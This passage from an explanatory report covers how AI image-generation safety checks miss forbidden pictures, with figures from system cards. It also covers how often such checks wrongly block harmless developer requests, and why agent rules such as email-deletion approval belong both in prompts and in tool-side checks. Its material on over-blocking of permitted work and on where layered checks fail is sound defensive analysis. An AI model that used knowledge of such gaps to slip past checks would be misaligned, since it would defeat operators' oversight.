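| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The second check helps, but less than it would if the two checks failed independently. In standard mode, independent checks would both miss 12.7% of 22.8%, or 2.9%, of the forbidden pictures. They missed 3.9%, so a picture that gets past one check is somewhat more likely than average to get past the other.

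In thinking mode, the checks missed a much larger share of the forbidden pictures, yet users would have seen slightly fewer of them overall. OpenAI explains that it trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, which left fewer forbidden ones for the checks to catch. Because the training and the external checks work together, the checks' detection rate alone is a poor measure of the whole system.

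OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the two newer models showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% and 1.41% of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. These differences could be due to chance. The contributions of the model and the checks varied by subject. For sexual content, the better of the two newer models produced a safe picture for 10.4% of prompts, and the checks blocked 89.1%. For violence, the figures were 83.1% and 16.3%.

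Even a 1% rate matters at OpenAI's scale. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), OpenAI's November announcement of the next version, puts worldwide use at 4 billion pictures a week. If one in 10,000 came from a prompt like those in the test, and the rate were still 1.09%, users would see about 4,400 unsafe pictures a week.

The card for Images 2.5 also describes its first layer as "safety prompts" and policy checks by a language model, whereas the previous card, for Images 2.0, described classifiers that checked requests. Part of the protection is therefore again a written instruction, though a separate model is used only to apply it. This is still better than an instruction in the user's own conversation, as long as the policy is short and the harness sends it in full with every request.

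Neither card reports how often the checks block harmless requests. In *API Issue*, a developer complains that the image interface refused requests that succeeded in ChatGPT. One request for six pictures returned none. The error named the stage (output) and the category (sexual), so the developer knew that a check had acted. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem for text in its system card for GPT-5.6. The new safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than before, but they also inconvenience harmless users, who can retry their prompts on a weaker model.

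### Why the rule should stay in the prompt as well

Agents still need written instructions alongside these checks. An agent without the approval rule in its prompt would keep trying to delete emails and keep getting errors. With the rule, it can plan for the approval from the start, perhaps by collecting all its suggestions in one list. In Sharma's test, a few lines of prompt text alone produced 67.0% compliance.

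A user can also write an instruction in seconds, for a purpose no developer expected. The office manager may want chairs that match the carpet, a polite tone with a helpful supplier, and no calls before nine. Building a gate for each preference would take longer than the purchase itself, and a mistake in matching the carpet is easy to correct. Pinning the text or adding it to a register of rules is enough for preferences like these.

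Keeping a rule in both the prompt and a tool creates a risk that the two versions will differ. If the company raises its spending limit from $100 to $200 in the prompt but not in the purchase tool, the agent will plan purchases that the tool rejects. Generating the check from the written rule, as ContextCov does, reduces this risk because a change to the instruction file leads to a new check.

Having both a safety instruction in the prompt and a check outside it also makes it harder to tell which one is working. If an agent never tries to delete anything, the check on its delete tool is never tested. The operator can test it by removing the instruction from the prompt, filling a dummy inbox with old newsletters and asking the agent to tidy up.
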